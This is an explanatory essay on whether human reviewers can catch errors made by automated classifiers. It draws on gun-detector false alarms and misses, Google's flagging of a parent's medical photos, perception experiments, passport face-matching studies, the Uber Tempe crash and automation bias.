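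A third reply is that the danger is real but comes from bad design. Gitau calls the principle of human control in medicine sound but says that automation bias threatens it, especially when pathologists are short of time and the software seems authoritative. Gitau's remedies include making it easy to disagree with the software, requiring doctors to document that they have confirmed a recommendation, and checking past errors for patterns. Gitau also warns that pathologists who leave routine cases to the software may gradually lose the skill to judge its output. The essay does not test these remedies, and they might not work. For instance, doctors can document that they have confirmed a recommendation without really checking it.

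Green's proposal also allows for good design, since an agency could still use human oversight if it had evidence that the oversight worked. The remaining disagreement is largely about the burden of proof. Most current policies let an agency adopt a system once it has assigned a person to check it, while Green's would require the agency to show first that the person catches the errors. That requirement seems right for gun detectors, because an agency can measure the acceptance rate in the formula, and a wrong guess may lead to an armed police response.

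The argument from accountability is harder to settle. A named person who approves each alert gives the public someone to question, as the line Omnilert quotes suggests. But that person may have had no say in buying the software, setting the threshold or deciding how many alerts to handle. In Baltimore County, the joint statement called for retraining staff, while the school superintendent defended the use of the software, according to Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*. Retraining may have been sensible if staff had not followed the protocols. It is also the sort of outcome Green warns about, in which the reviewers take the blame and the system stays in place.

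### Errors that never reach the reviewer

Even a perfect reviewer of alerts can correct only false alarms, because a missed gun raises no alert. The number of guns that go unreported after review is therefore

$$\text{missed guns} = \text{guns that raise no alert} + \text{real alerts that the reviewer rejects}$$

Reviewers can't recover guns the detector missed, and they can only add to the misses by rejecting correct alerts. In the earlier example of the million video clips, the detector missed one gun in ten. If the reviewer wrongly rejects one of the nine correct alerts, the number of missed guns doubles, even if the same reviewer removes all 1,000 false alarms. Lowering the detector's threshold could reduce the misses, and reviewers make it practical to tolerate the additional false alarms. This is the best argument for ZeroEyes' approach, although the extra detections would come from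 the lower threshold rather than from the reviewers.

On 22 January 2025 a 17-year-old student shot and killed a 16-year-old girl, Josselin Corea Escalante, in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, and then killed himself. Two other students were injured. The school had Omnilert's gun detector. Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026) says the company had marketed it as able to detect firearms "before a shot is fired". In *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*, Musa reports that Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, told CNN the system sends a picture and a short video of each detection to a person for verification. The detector raised no alert before the shooting began, so there was nothing to send for verification.

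The school district and Omnilert give different explanations. The district said the student was too far from the cameras. Omnilert said its software did not malfunction and that the district had connected it to only about a quarter of the school's cameras. According to the company's statement in WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, the one connected camera in the cafeteria pointed at a different part of the room, and the student seems to have kept the gun hidden until then. The same camera later triggered an alert when police officers drew their guns, which suggests that the software was running and could detect a gun in view.

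If Omnilert is right that no image the classifier received showed the student's gun, the classifier made no error, but the system as a whole still missed the gun. Omnilert adds that a person monitoring that camera could not have seen the gun either. That is probably true, but it applies to only one camera, and the company's explanation implies that nobody would have received alerts from the other three quarters of the cameras.

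An alert might also have come too late. The student fired ten shots within 17 seconds of entering the cafeteria, according to Maury County Source's *New Details Emerge One Year After Antioch High School Shooting* (2026). Fraser told CNN that the technology usually starts an emergency response less than 20 seconds after it detects a weapon. Even if the technology had detected the gun at the cafeteria door, the shooting could have ended before anyone outside the room responded.

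Antonyous Henin, one of the injured students, is suing Omnilert. After the shooting, the district connected the software to more cameras and installed a second detection system, from Evolv, in all its middle and high schools. These measures change what the machines can detect, which a more careful reviewer could not have done.

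## Whether a reviewer can recognise the error from what is shown

A person checking a gun detector's alerts sees only a picture or short clip that the detector has already marked as a possible gun. Darker, Gale and Blechko (2008), in *CCTV as an automated sensor for firearms detection*, measured how well camera operators spot guns and concluded that they are able to. But the pictures are often poor, whether they show a gun or a harmless object such as an umbrella or a clarinet. ZeroEyes warns in its marketing that "clean examples are the exception" and that guns on real cameras tend to be partly hidden, at odd angles or in low resolution.

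Suppose a camera's picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers a width of 30 metres at the distance where a student is standing. Each metre then gets 64 pixels. A clarinet is about 66 centimetres long and its tube about 3 centimetres thick, so it appears as a dark line 42 pixels long and 2 pixels wide. Most of its keys are smaller than one pixel, so enlarging the picture won't reveal them.

### A clarinet in Florida

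On 9 December 2025 police rushed to Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, after an alert from ZeroEyes' system. According to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025), the alert described a man in camouflage holding a suspected weapon "in the position of a shouldered rifle". The school went into lockdown. An officer searching classrooms found no gunman and heard no commotion. Dispatchers then said that, on a closer look, the weapon might be a band instrument. The officer went to the band room, where students were hiding, and found a boy with a clarinet.

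The boy had come to a Christmas-themed dress-up day as a military character from the film *Red One*. His costume included a tactical vest, according to the police report described in News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025). He said he hadn't realised how he was holding the clarinet, and police took no further action. In a letter to families, the principal didn't mention the costume and asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon.

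ZeroEyes' analysts saw the picture before the police did and passed it on. The company says it hires people with military or police experience who are very good at identifying guns. Its co-founder, Sam Alaimo, told the Post that the image strongly resembled "a shooter about to do something bad". The clothes, the pose and the long thin object all suggested a gunman, even though a clarinet and a rifle have entirely different uses.

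It is unclear what the dispatchers saw that the analysts had not. The Post reports that they looked again at the flagged image, and News 6 that they reviewed the school's security cameras. If they saw the same image, it contained enough to raise doubt, and the analysts either missed this or decided to send the alert anyway. If the dispatchers looked at other footage, the analysts may have judged their image as well as anyone could, and the problem may have been that the system showed them too little. The dispatchers also had more time and may already have known that an officer had found nobody.

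### Recognising an object and forwarding a doubt

Alaimo told the Post, "We don't think we made an error, nor does the school." He said that superintendents and police chiefs want an alert even "if you have a fraction of a doubt". The district's superintendent also said that the system had worked as intended, according to News 6. But TechSpot wrote that the human layer had apparently failed. That is true if the analysts' job is to identify the object, but Alaimo describes their job as deciding whether police should go to the school.

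The two can come apart. Let q be the chance, in the analyst's judgement, that the object is a gun. Forwarding the picture has the lower expected cost when

$$q > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

where C_false is the cost of sending police to a harmless object and C_miss is the cost of holding back a real gun. If holding back a gun is 99 times as bad, the analyst should forward anything with more than a 1% chance of being one. An analyst who is 95% sure that the object is a clarinet should still send the alert. The false alarm in Florida is therefore not proof that anybody at ZeroEyes took the clarinet for a rifle.

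This defence is coherent, but it weakens the case for human review. Under the 1% rule, a reviewer removes only the errors they are at least 99% sure about, so an error has to be obvious from the picture, not just to someone in the corridor. Reviewers will usually pass on an alert with a blurred picture. In the earlier example of the million video clips, about 0.9% of alerts showed a gun. If the picture gave the analyst almost no information, the chance of a gun would stay close to 1%, and a small hint such as a camouflage jacket could raise it above the threshold.

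The ratio of 99 is also a choice. Sending armed police to look for a child in a costume is dangerous, and someone who gives that danger more weight would require stronger evidence before sending them. Alaimo gave no figure for how much doubt is enough.

Alaimo's two remarks fit different explanations. If the image strongly resembled a shooter, the analysts may have failed to recognise the clarinet. If a fraction of a doubt was enough, they may have suspected it was a clarinet and forwarded the picture as a precaution. A record of what the analyst believed at the time would help distinguish these explanations. Another possible influence, which Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union suggested to the Post, is that a person with only seconds to decide will tend to accept a computer's report of a gun.

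### The father's photographs

A sharper picture would not have helped in the case that *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (The New York Times, 2022) describes. In February 2021, a San Francisco father whom the article calls Mark photographed a painful swelling in his young son's groin. A nurse had asked the family to send pictures before a video appointment, and the doctor used them to diagnose the problem and prescribe antibiotics. Mark's phone copied the photographs to Google's servers, where a classifier that looks for new images of child sexual abuse flagged them. Mark lost access to his Google account two days after taking the photographs.

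The Times reports that a human moderator looks at flagged photographs to confirm that they meet the legal definition of abuse material. Google then locks the account, searches it for more such material and reports the user to a national clearing house. Claire Lilley, Google's head of child safety operations, said that reviewers had not detected a rash or redness in Mark's photographs. She added that Google had consulted paediatricians so that reviewers would understand conditions that might appear in medical pictures.

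People reviewed the photographs, and Google had tried to prepare them for this situation, but they looked for a medical purpose in the image itself. Mark had photographed a swelling, which is hard to judge without a comparison and can occur without a rash. The facts that explained the pictures were in the nurse's request and the doctor's diagnosis. The Times reporter, who saw the photographs, called the decision to flag them understandable.

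Police who had those facts reached the opposite conclusion. San Francisco police obtained a warrant for everything in Mark's account, and their investigator found that no crime had occurred. Google had also flagged a Houston father's photographs of a sick child at almost the same time. A detective quickly cleared him after seeing his messages with the paediatrician.

Mark appealed and described the infection, and Google turned him down within days without giving a reason. He appealed again with the police report and failed again, so missing information doesn't explain the refusals. Google said it stood by its decisions in both fathers' cases. Lilley also mentioned a video in Mark's account, from six months earlier, of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark couldn't remember it but thought it sounded like a morning with his wife and son. A reviewer can't tell that from the video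 either, since it need not show who the woman is.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, blamed Google's "failed human review process". This seems too harsh for the first review, because a reviewer can't recognise a fact that the picture doesn't contain. The criticism is fairer when applied to the appeals. An accused person's explanation may be false, but a police report based on the whole account is much harder to dismiss. Google now allows two appeals in such cases, and users can add information to the second.

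The Times found only these two cases, while Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over abuse material in 2021. These figures are weak evidence of how often the reviewers are wrong, because people have strong reasons to keep quiet about such an accusation.

### Tools mistaken for guns

Experiments can separate what people see from how they respond, which is hard to do with real alerts. In 2001 the psychologist Keith Payne introduced a task in which a face appears on a screen for a fifth of a second, followed briefly by a gun or a tool. People have to say whether they saw a gun or a tool, and in one version they have about half a second to answer. They mistook tools for guns more often after a Black face than after a white one.

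Payne, Shimizu and Jacoby (2005), in *Mental control and visual illusions*, tested whether people in this task really believe they have seen a gun. In their first experiment, 33 students called 11% of tools guns after a Black face and 9% after a white face. They called 6% and 8% of guns tools. Payne and colleagues describe such results with two numbers. D is the ability to tell the objects apart, and A is the tendency to answer "gun" when that ability fails:

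$$P(\text{"gun"} \mid \text{gun}) = D + (1-D)A$$

$$P(\text{"gun"} \mid \text{tool}) = (1-D)A$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives D, which is 0.94 − 0.11 = 0.83 after a Black face and 0.92 − 0.09 = 0.83 after a white face. The race of the face did not affect how well the students could tell guns from tools, but it did affect their guesses, with A averaging 0.63 after Black faces and 0.48 after white ones.

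After each answer, once the object had left the screen, the students rated their confidence with no time limit. They were very confident in their correct answers and hardly confident at all in their wrong ones. In a second experiment, 33 other students could answer again at their own pace. D rose from 0.77 to 0.97, and the effect of race disappeared. In most of the errors, it seems, the students had seen the tool but pressed the wrong key. Payne and colleagues couldn't rule out an illusion lasting a few hundred milliseconds, but that would matter little to someone with several seconds to decide.

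Rivers (2017), in *The Weapons Identification Task*, repeated the original experiments with 82 students, using new faces and objects. With half a second to answer, the students mistook 47% of tools for guns after Black faces and 39% after white ones. With a full second, the figures were 19% and 15%. Rivers also analysed the earlier studies and found no sign that selective publication had produced the effect, though he had not publicly preregistered his own replication. Researchers still disagree about the cause, as Laukenmann notes in a dissertation on the task. *Priors and prejudice*, a review of how expectations shape the perception of other people, treats the effect as a change in what people see.

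Most of the errors disappeared when people had time, which is encouraging for a reviewer with a clear picture and a few seconds. But the pictures in Payne's experiments were easy to identify. Payne and colleagues expected that when people had plenty of time but the object was ambiguous, errors would come from expectations influencing what they saw. They had not yet tested that combination, which most resembles the situation of an analyst studying a blurred still.

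Under the two equations, people call 11% of tools guns when D is 0.83 and A is 0.63. If blur cut D to 0.3, a hypothetical value, and A stayed the same, they would call 44% of tools guns. A camouflage costume, or the word "gun" on the screen, might also raise A.

### Pictures made to fool machines

People can also make the same errors as a machine when they see a picture only briefly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs so that ten image networks would misclassify them, for instance by labelling a cat as a dog. They showed the pictures to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between the two animals. People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals. They also made more mistakes than when the researchers added the same pattern upside down,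 so loss of picture quality can't be the whole explanation.

In another part of the experiment, both available answers were wrong. People might see an aeroplane that the researchers had altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They picked the answer the alteration was aimed at more often than chance. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that subtler alterations influence people too.

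Elsayed and colleagues write that when people had unlimited time, the alterations generally did not change what they thought the picture showed. This was tested less thoroughly, partly through an email survey of 13 people, but it is consistent with the weapon experiments. It is safer to assume that a reviewer's errors are independent of the machine's when the reviewer has time to look, and any reviewer gets far more than 63 milliseconds.

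In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people that a machine had labelled each picture as a familiar object, and asked them to "think like a machine" (the wording in the paper's 2018 version) and work out which label it had given. In eight experiments with five sets of images, people picked the machine's label more often than chance, even for patterns that looked like nonsense.

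*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes how much this agreement means, attributing much of it to educated guesses from simple features such as colour, helped by a short list of possible answers. In experiments that controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell to near chance.

Even the stronger result wouldn't show that people make the machine's mistakes, because someone can see why a program called a crumpled bag a gun and still know that it's a bag. But the dispute also matters for review because the agreement depended on which answers people could choose from. A reviewer who has to choose between "gun" and "not a gun" isn't prompted to consider that the object might be a clarinet.

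### Look-alikes at the passport office

Face recognition produces near errors, because a false match shows a different person who looks like the right one. When somebody applies for an Australian passport, software searches existing passport photographs for similar faces, and a staff member checks whether any of them shows the applicant under another name. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, recreated this check with real passport photographs. Participants had up to 18 seconds to check each list of eight faces, and half of the lists included an older picture of the applicant.

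| Group | People tested | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who do these checks at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Somebody who answered "no match" every time would have scored 50% while catching no fraud. Officers' scores ranged from 20% to 85%, and years of service made no difference to them.

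Passport photographs have to meet strict standards, so poor pictures are not the main reason for the errors. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* cites error rates of up to 20% even for good digital photographs with similar lighting and poses. Passport officers also make errors when they compare a photograph with a person standing in front of them. In an experiment by White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, they accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else.

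The software also makes the check harder. People were wrong about 30% of the time in an older experiment with line-ups of ten faces, but more than half the time in the passport test. Ageing explains some of the difference, because the passport photographs of the same person were taken years apart. But it can't explain why people did so badly on lists that didn't include the applicant. White and colleagues suggest that software searching more than a million photographs finds closer look-alikes than researchers can find by hand in a small collection. If so, a more powerful search gives the reviewer false matches that are harder to reject.

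Another result in the same data is consistent with this. People did slightly better with applicants who were not white (52% of lists correct, against 48% for white applicants), although earlier studies had found that people are worse at matching faces of another ethnicity. About three quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had fewer people to search for close look-alikes of the other applicants, which may explain the difference. White and colleagues had not planned this comparison and are not certain of the explanation.

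People named nearly all the out-of-place objects in STRANGE-Bench's artificial scenes. Together with the passport results, this suggests that reviewers are better at catching confusions between unlike things than between similar ones. But the gap between the two results doesn't show how much the unlikeness helps, because the tasks also differed. The passport task involved comparing nine faces, whereas people in STRANGE-Bench named an object, such as a toaster, without first being told that a machine had identified it as something else.

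A direct test would give the same reviewers both kinds of false alarm, with equally good pictures and equal time, and count how many of each they accept. None of these experiments does that. A company like ZeroEyes could start with its own records by comparing the share of toy guns that its analysts forward with the share of musical instruments and umbrellas. It would have to record how each object looked as well as what it was, because a clarinet on the shoulder of a boy in camouflage is harder to reject than a clarinet in its case.

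## Whether a reviewer keeps noticing rare events

The third premise of the argument for human review is that the reviewer keeps looking carefully. A person who would recognise a clarinet in one picture may look less carefully at the thousandth. The threat to this premise depends on how often the machine is right.

Someone who checks a gun detector's alerts finds that nearly all of them are false. In the example of the million video clips, about one alert in 112 showed a gun, so a reviewer who cancelled every alert without looking would be right 99.1% of the time but would reject all nine real guns. A person supervising a self-driving car sees it do nearly everything right, learns not to intervene, and may fail to intervene when the car is about to hit somebody.

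A reviewer's habits can make absurd errors easier or harder to catch. Someone who reviews gun-detection alerts sees snack bags and umbrellas all day, so a habit of cancelling alerts helps remove these errors. The main fear is that the reviewer will also cancel an alert for a real gun. Absurd errors are rare for someone supervising a self-driving car, or for a moderator confirming the deletions of a spam filter that is nearly always right, so a habit of accepting the system's decisions makes them easier to miss.

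### Watching when little happens

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed signals during long watches. In experiments published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed more double jumps after the first half hour of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

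Lisanne Bainbridge applied such findings to automated industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, including watching the automation for rare failures. Bainbridge argued that people do this job badly because even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour over something that hardly ever changes. Adding an alarm doesn't solve the problem, since somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails. People who seldom do the work by hand also lose the skill they need to take over.

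The car supervisor's job closely resembles Mackworth's task, because a hazard can appear and be gone within seconds. Someone reviewing alerts, however, is prompted to look each time, and the picture can stay on the screen. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, makes the same distinction between vigilance experiments, in which the signal is brief, and screening, in which an expert studies an image for as long as necessary. Experiments on searching images are therefore a better guide than vigilance experiments to what people reviewing alerts will miss.

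### Searching for what is seldom there

In the best-known of these experiments, by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), volunteers searched cluttered displays made to resemble X-rays of luggage and said whether each contained a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This tendency to miss things more often when they are rare is called the prevalence effect.

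In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff ran a modified version of the experiment. Ten volunteers looked for a tool among toys, clothes, birds and fruit. Another ten did the same but could press an extra key to reverse their previous answer.

| Share of displays with a tool | Tools missed, no correction key | False alarms, no correction key | Tools missed, with correction key |
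|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 10% |

Without the key, misses rose as tools became rarer, but false alarms fell. This pattern suggests a change in the searcher's criterion, meaning how much evidence a person wants before answering "present". Signal detection theory separates the criterion from the ability to tell the two kinds of display apart. If H is the share of targets that people find, F is their false-alarm rate, and z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, then

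$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means a stricter criterion. When half of the displays had a tool, H was 0.90 and F was 0.007. The z values are 1.28 and −2.46, so d′ is about 3.7 and c is about 0.6. When 2% had a tool, the z values are 0.50 and −3.24, so d′ is again about 3.7, but c is about 1.4. These values suggest that the volunteers could tell the displays apart equally well in both conditions but needed much more evidence to answer "present" when tools were rare. The calculation is rough, because it uses group averages and the lowest false-alarm rate comes from only about six errors.

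A stricter criterion is sometimes the right choice. Under the rule from the clarinet case, if the two errors are equally bad, "present" is the better answer only when a target is more likely than not. Reaching that point takes evidence 99 times as strong when 1% of pictures show a target as when half of them do. But if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, this cancels out the rarity of targets, and the criterion need not be stricter. The volunteers' shift would have been sensible if the two errors had mattered equally. But Fleck and Mitroff had told them that they must not miss a "dangerous" item and had warned them against answering "absent" automatically, and they still missed 31% of the targets.

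When targets are rare, people also inspect less of the display before answering "absent", and most of their misses come from this incomplete search, according to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage X-rays, likewise reports that searchers look directly at fewer objects.

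Fleck and Mitroff proposed a third explanation, that people often see the rare target but have already pressed the wrong key. Their volunteers responded 231 milliseconds faster on the displays before a miss than on those before a correct detection. They then slowed down right after a miss, although nobody had told them they had made one. When they had a key to correct their answers, they missed only 10% of the rarest tools, and Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity has no effect when people can correct themselves.

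That conclusion is too strong, because misses in the group with the key still rose from 4% to 10%, and with ten people a real rise of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Wolfe's laboratory also found that miss rates stayed fairly high when a penalty for fast answers made people slow down. Haste is even less able to explain a later experiment by Wolfe and Michael Van Wert, whose abstract is quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection*. When 98% of simulated bags contained a target, false alarms went up, but people did not answer "present" any faster.

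That last result also applies to the habit of approving. People become more likely to report a target that isn't there when they nearly always find one, and more likely to overlook a target when they seldom find one.

How much of this applies to gun alerts depends on why reviewers miss rare events. A detector draws a box around the suspicious object, so the reviewer has little to search, and stopping early should matter less. Reviewers may still require the marked object to look more like a gun before they confirm the alert. They may also click "dismiss" too hastily, though an undo button might help with that. People who watch live video may face another difficulty. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes misses in moving displays to the level of activation an item must reach before the searcher responds, rather than to giving up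 early.

### Professionals

Volunteers in a laboratory have little at stake, so trained people might do better. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this at an urban hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the breast screening service's ordinary work, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer.

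The radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in their ordinary work, more than double the share they missed when reading the same images in a test session. False alarms were somewhat less common in the ordinary work. The difficulty of the images can't explain the gap, but other differences might explain part of it, such as interruptions in a working clinic or extra care in a test session. Wolfe estimates that rarity may account for perhaps half of the errors in breast screening, where only three or four women in every thousand have cancer. The estimate is tentative, partly because the study used fairly subtle cancers.

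Wolfe reports similar effects in specialists who read cervical smears and in newly trained airport screeners. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, published in January 2026, adds that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards become rare, and calls the effect stubborn. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* mentions miss rates of up to 95% among baggage screeners. Without a comparison in which the same items were common, we can't tell how much of that miss rate is due to rarity rather than to the items being hard to see.

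How often each kind of target appears also seems to matter. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a phone game in which players screen luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may have been harder to recognise. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a reviewer who regularly sees handguns could still overlook an unusual weapon.

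Some studies don't find the effect. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large laboratory study from 2003 in which rarity made no significant difference to radiologists' accuracy. They point out that radiologists usually spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, whereas the volunteers answered in less than three seconds. A later result from Evans and colleagues suggests that extra time alone doesn't prevent the effect in a real clinic. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no effect even in novices, perhaps because its task was fairly easy.

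Gun review is closer in speed to baggage screening than to radiology. Airport screeners take three to five seconds per bag on average, and ZeroEyes says its analysts can verify a detection and send an alert in as little as three to five seconds. If the effect is weak in easy tasks, a reviewer will probably still notice a rifle in clear view after hundreds of umbrellas. The risk of a miss is greater when the gun is small or half-hidden, as ZeroEyes says it usually is in the images its analysts review.

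### When most alarms are false

People can also stop responding to alarms, as the staff reportedly did in the school district that a ZeroEyes customer described. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. In laboratory experiments by James Bliss and colleagues (1995), most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. A reviewer who responded at that rate to the alerts from the million video clips would respond to fewer than 1% of them. But the participants had no picture to check and could only guess which alarms to trust, so a reviewer with a clear picture can do far better.

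Evidence from workplaces is mixed. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital, where most alarms from patient monitors required no action. Nurses responded more slowly the more of these alarms they had been exposed to in the previous two hours. This fits the cry-wolf effect, but nurses with many alarms may also be slower because their patients need more care.

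Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2009) found that nearly half of the alerts warning air traffic controllers of a possible collision were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond and showed no sign of ignoring more of the true ones. Controllers had often dealt with the conflict before the alert sounded, because they were already following the aircraft on radar.

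A person reviewing a gun detector's alerts has no such independent view of the school and may receive a hundred false alerts for each real one. Their situation is probably closer to the nurses', except that they can look at a picture without walking to another room. False alarms should do the least damage where checking is quick and the picture clearly shows whether the alert is real.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

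On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with an operator behind the wheel. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died. The US National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists the labels that the system gave her:

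| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
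| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system never labelled her a pedestrian. Whenever its label for her changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore couldn't recognize that she was steadily crossing the road, even though its sensors had been detecting her for more than five seconds. Uber's engineers also hadn't programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

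The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed it to delay braking for one second after such a detection, without giving a warning. The company said it feared that false alarms would cause unnecessary violent manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to notice the danger and take over during that second. When the second ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash, so the system sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

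Human review was the remedy for false alarms, as it is for gun detectors. But unlike an analyst who receives alerts, the operator had nothing to prompt her to look until a fifth of a second before the crash. In Baum and Laux's terms she was a switch, so the car would keep driving unless she intervened.

An attentive operator could probably have stopped the car or at least reduced the force of the impact. The NTSB found that streetlights lit the woman's path and that nothing blocked the view. Drivers coming out of a bend don't usually scan beyond their own lane. After allowing for this, the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond.

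Records from a video service show that the operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She last looked down six seconds before impact, for five seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction at that time.

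The operator was breaking a company rule against using phones, whereas Mackworth's volunteers were trying to watch the dial, so her case may be weaker evidence about the limits of attention. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, but it also called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which means monitoring a machine poorly, usually because it seldom fails. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same road, and nothing had happened. Someone who repeatedly looks away without consequence has less and less reason to think that watching matters.

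She was not the only one. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. It checked the videos infrequently, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation, so the true number could have been much higher. Human review depends on the reviewer continuing to watch, so it makes little difference whether these operators couldn't do that or chose not to.

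The NTSB also found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of complacency, and had made it worse. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's before the crash. About five months earlier, Uber had gone from two people in each car to one. It said that a new tablet had made the second person's note-taking simple enough for the driver to do. The change also removed a second person who could watch the road and who might have objected to the television show.

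Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. That left the job to a person whom Uber seldom checked. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman moved, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

According to research cited by the NTSB, people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail, so improving a classifier can weaken the review. In the earlier example, the swayed reviewer accepted 43% of the classifier's 2,000 errors, or 860. If engineers halved the errors and the reviewer then accepted 86% of the remaining 1,000, 860 would still get through. No study cited here shows such a steep decline in detection, but a company that measures only the classifier's error rate would not notice it.

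After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away from the road for several seconds. The NTSB wrote that these changes begin to address the problem. The cameras can detect an operator watching a phone, but not one who faces the road while thinking about something else.

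## Whether a reviewer will overrule the machine

A reviewer who looks carefully at an alert and recognises a clarinet still has to reject the alert. The fourth premise of the argument for human review is that people are willing to do this. The main threat to this premise is automation bias, which can mean trusting a machine when it raises no alert as well as when it does.

Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into two types. An error of commission is following a machine's wrong advice, as when a security analyst confirms an alert about a clarinet. An error of omission is missing something because the machine did not flag it, as when a guard overlooks a rifle on a live camera feed because the software raised no alert. Errors of omission mainly concern people who see more than the alerts, such as guards, doctors and drivers.

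### When following the machine is reasonable

Following a machine isn't always a bias. Suppose a program and a person answer the same yes-or-no question. The program is right with probability r, the person is right with probability h, and their errors are independent. If they disagree, the chance that the program is right is

$$P(\text{program right} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{r(1-h)}{r(1-h) + h(1-r)}$$

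With r = 0.9 and h = 0.8, the chance that the program is right when the two disagree is 0.69. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the person should accept the program's answer, even though this means accepting all of its errors. With h = 0.99, the chance falls to 0.08, and the person should keep their own answer. In general, the person should side with whichever of the two is more accurate on that kind of case. An experiment in which people accept wrong advice therefore shows a bias only if they had good enough evidence to reject it.

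Accuracy on that kind of case can differ greatly from overall accuracy. In the example of the million video clips, the detector got 99.9% of the clips right, but fewer than 1% of its alerts were correct. When a reviewer clearly sees an umbrella, an alert from such a detector gives them almost no reason to doubt it.

### Wrong advice in a simulated cockpit

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which people did have the evidence they needed. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students flew a simple simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick and pressed buttons when gauges entered a red zone or their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction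 for another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map never were.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Almost a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

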